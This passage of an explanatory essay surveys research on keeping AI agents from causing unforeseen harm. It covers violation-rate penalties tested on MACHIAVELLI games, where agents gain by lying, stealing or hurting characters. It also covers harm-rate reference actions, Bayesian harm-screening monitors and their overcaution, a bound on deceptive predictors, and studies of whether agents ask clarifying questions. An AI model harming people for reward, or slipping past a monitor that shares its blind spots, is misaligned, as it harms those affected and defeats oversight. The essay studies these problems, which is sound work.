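With a step size η of 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in ten has a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations can't exceed the target if the default action is harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish it from other actions.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. The table shows results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps each.

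| Method | Violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations without any apparent loss of reward. Stricter targets reduced reward. In a second test, on software repair, violations also stayed close to the targets.

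This is good evidence that the method can control harms that somebody recognizes, but it is little help with the valley. In the experiment, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counted the violations each available action would involve, and those counts determined both the default action and the losses used to adjust λ. The agent was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the judge would probably often miss the harms the agent overlooked. Raising λ after the road has destroyed the valley would also be too late. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method needs a harmless default and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

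### When doing nothing is not harmless

Any penalty for side effects needs a standard of comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) discusses three. Comparing the world with its starting state can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as a natural flood. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted can penalize the effects of a single action several times. The paper therefore compares each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step, which guarantees that doing nothing is never penalized. This is reasonable in the road example, but in the food example it means that an agent can let the famine continue without any penalty.

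*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an action by its outcome minus β times its harm rate, which is roughly the chance that the action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would. The designers can specify the reference action or take it from an existing policy.

Suppose that sending food aid to a valley would help 30 of every 100 households and leave 2 worse off, perhaps because they sell grain. If the reference is to do nothing, sending food has a harm rate of 2% and withholding it has a harm rate of 0%. If the reference is to send food, withholding it has a harm rate of 30% and sending it has a harm rate of 0%. The designers can therefore make neglect count as harm only by deciding in advance that the valley should normally get food. That is a judgment about what the valley is owed, which no mathematical property of the penalty can settle. If the designers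 use the existing policy as the reference and the valley has never received food, the reference will be to do nothing.

### Screening actions with a separate predictor

One system could plan the road and another could judge whether it is safe. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose that the second system estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a limit. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, this system uses many theories of the world and is cautious about which ones it relies on.

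Suppose three theories of the valley have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the chance of serious harm from the road is 1%, 10% and 90% under them, respectively. The weighted average is 6.8%. One of the paper's cautious rules instead uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted chance of harm. These products are 0.008, 0.015 and 0.045, so the rule uses the third theory's estimate of 90%.

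Another rule takes the highest estimate among theories that are plausible enough. A theory is plausible enough if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more likely theories.

| Rule | Estimated chance of harm | Decision with a limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 6.8% | Allow |
| Highest plausible estimate, α = 0.10 | 10% | Allow |
| Highest plausible estimate, α = 0.04 | 90% | Block |
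| Highest product | 90% | Block |

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest plausible estimate is never below the true chance of harm. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1%, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.0005. The system would then have to consider some theories with odds of about 2,000 to 1 against them.

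In their experiment, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if any reward was too high. With a very small α, the system blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

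A limit on the absolute chance of harm would also work badly for the relief agent. A 10% limit would block food that had a 20% chance of causing serious harm, even if withholding it meant a 60% chance of serious harm from famine.

The later proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) handles this case better because it compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with what they would be if the system abstained. The chance of harm is 20% if the food is sent and 60% if it isn't, so sending it lowers the log-odds from 0.41 to −1.39, a drop of about 1.8, and the system would allow it. But a system that only screens proposals can't send food unless the agent proposes it.

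The 2026 paper is mainly about how to make the predictor honest. The predictor's training data would label most sentences as claims that somebody made. A ministry's statement that the valley is empty would be recorded as "the ministry reported that the valley is empty", so the predictor could treat the claim as possibly false. Training would reward the predictor only for explaining a fixed dataset well, never for a prediction's effects on the world, so that it has no incentive to mislead people to bring about some outcome.

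The paper gives a bound on the chance that training still produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 10, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards doing so. Neither R nor C has been measured, and a flaw in either argument would weaken the bound.

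More importantly for the valley, the bound concerns predictors that mislead and excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. An honest predictor that had read only the road planner's records would report that the road is safe.

A predictor trained on broader data could still catch the planner's mistake. If that data includes a traveller's diary or a linguist's field notes that mention people in the valley, the predictor might account for them even though the planner's map omits them. This is the strongest reason to separate the two systems, but it doesn't apply if both learned from the same records.

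Missing records can also mislead the predictor about harm itself. The 2024 paper considers two theories that differ only in that one predicts the harm that occurred and the other predicts the harm that somebody recorded. While the records are accurate, the evidence can't favour either theory. If recording fails, the data match the theory about recorded harm, and the theory about actual harm tends to lose probability. So if people in the valley die and no clinic reports it, a predictor that learns from clinic reports may become more confident that nothing is wrong.

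### Whether language-model agents ask

These methods mostly concern ideal agents or small experiments. Benchmarks for actual AI agents rarely test whether an agent foresees what its actions will do. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 benchmarks for agents that use computers or robots and found that only 5 explicitly assess this ability. Most of the 64 test whether the agent can carry out the action.

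Some newer tests check whether agents ask when their instructions are incomplete. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) modifies two existing benchmarks by removing information from half the tasks. In an online shop, the agent may have to buy a product without being told the colour or material. In a simulated household, it may be told to put "something" in a container. The other half of the tasks are complete, so an agent that always asked would be wrong half the time, and the test can detect asking too much as well as too little.

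*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how often three models asked the user questions without being prompted to. Each model attempted 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information and had a tool for asking.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
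| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never asked |

All three are older models, and newer ones may behave differently. The results also don't show how often the agents noticed the gap and chose to guess. Still, even the model that asked most often did not ask in nearly half the sessions.

In both papers, the missing information was removed from the instructions, so the user can supply it. The valley case is harder because the user may not know about its inhabitants either. An agent that asked a ministry which route it preferred would pass a test of this kind and could still build the road through the inhabitants' homes. Timing also matters, because a shopping agent that asks about colour halfway through its search can usually start again, but a road planner that waits that long may already have cleared the forest.
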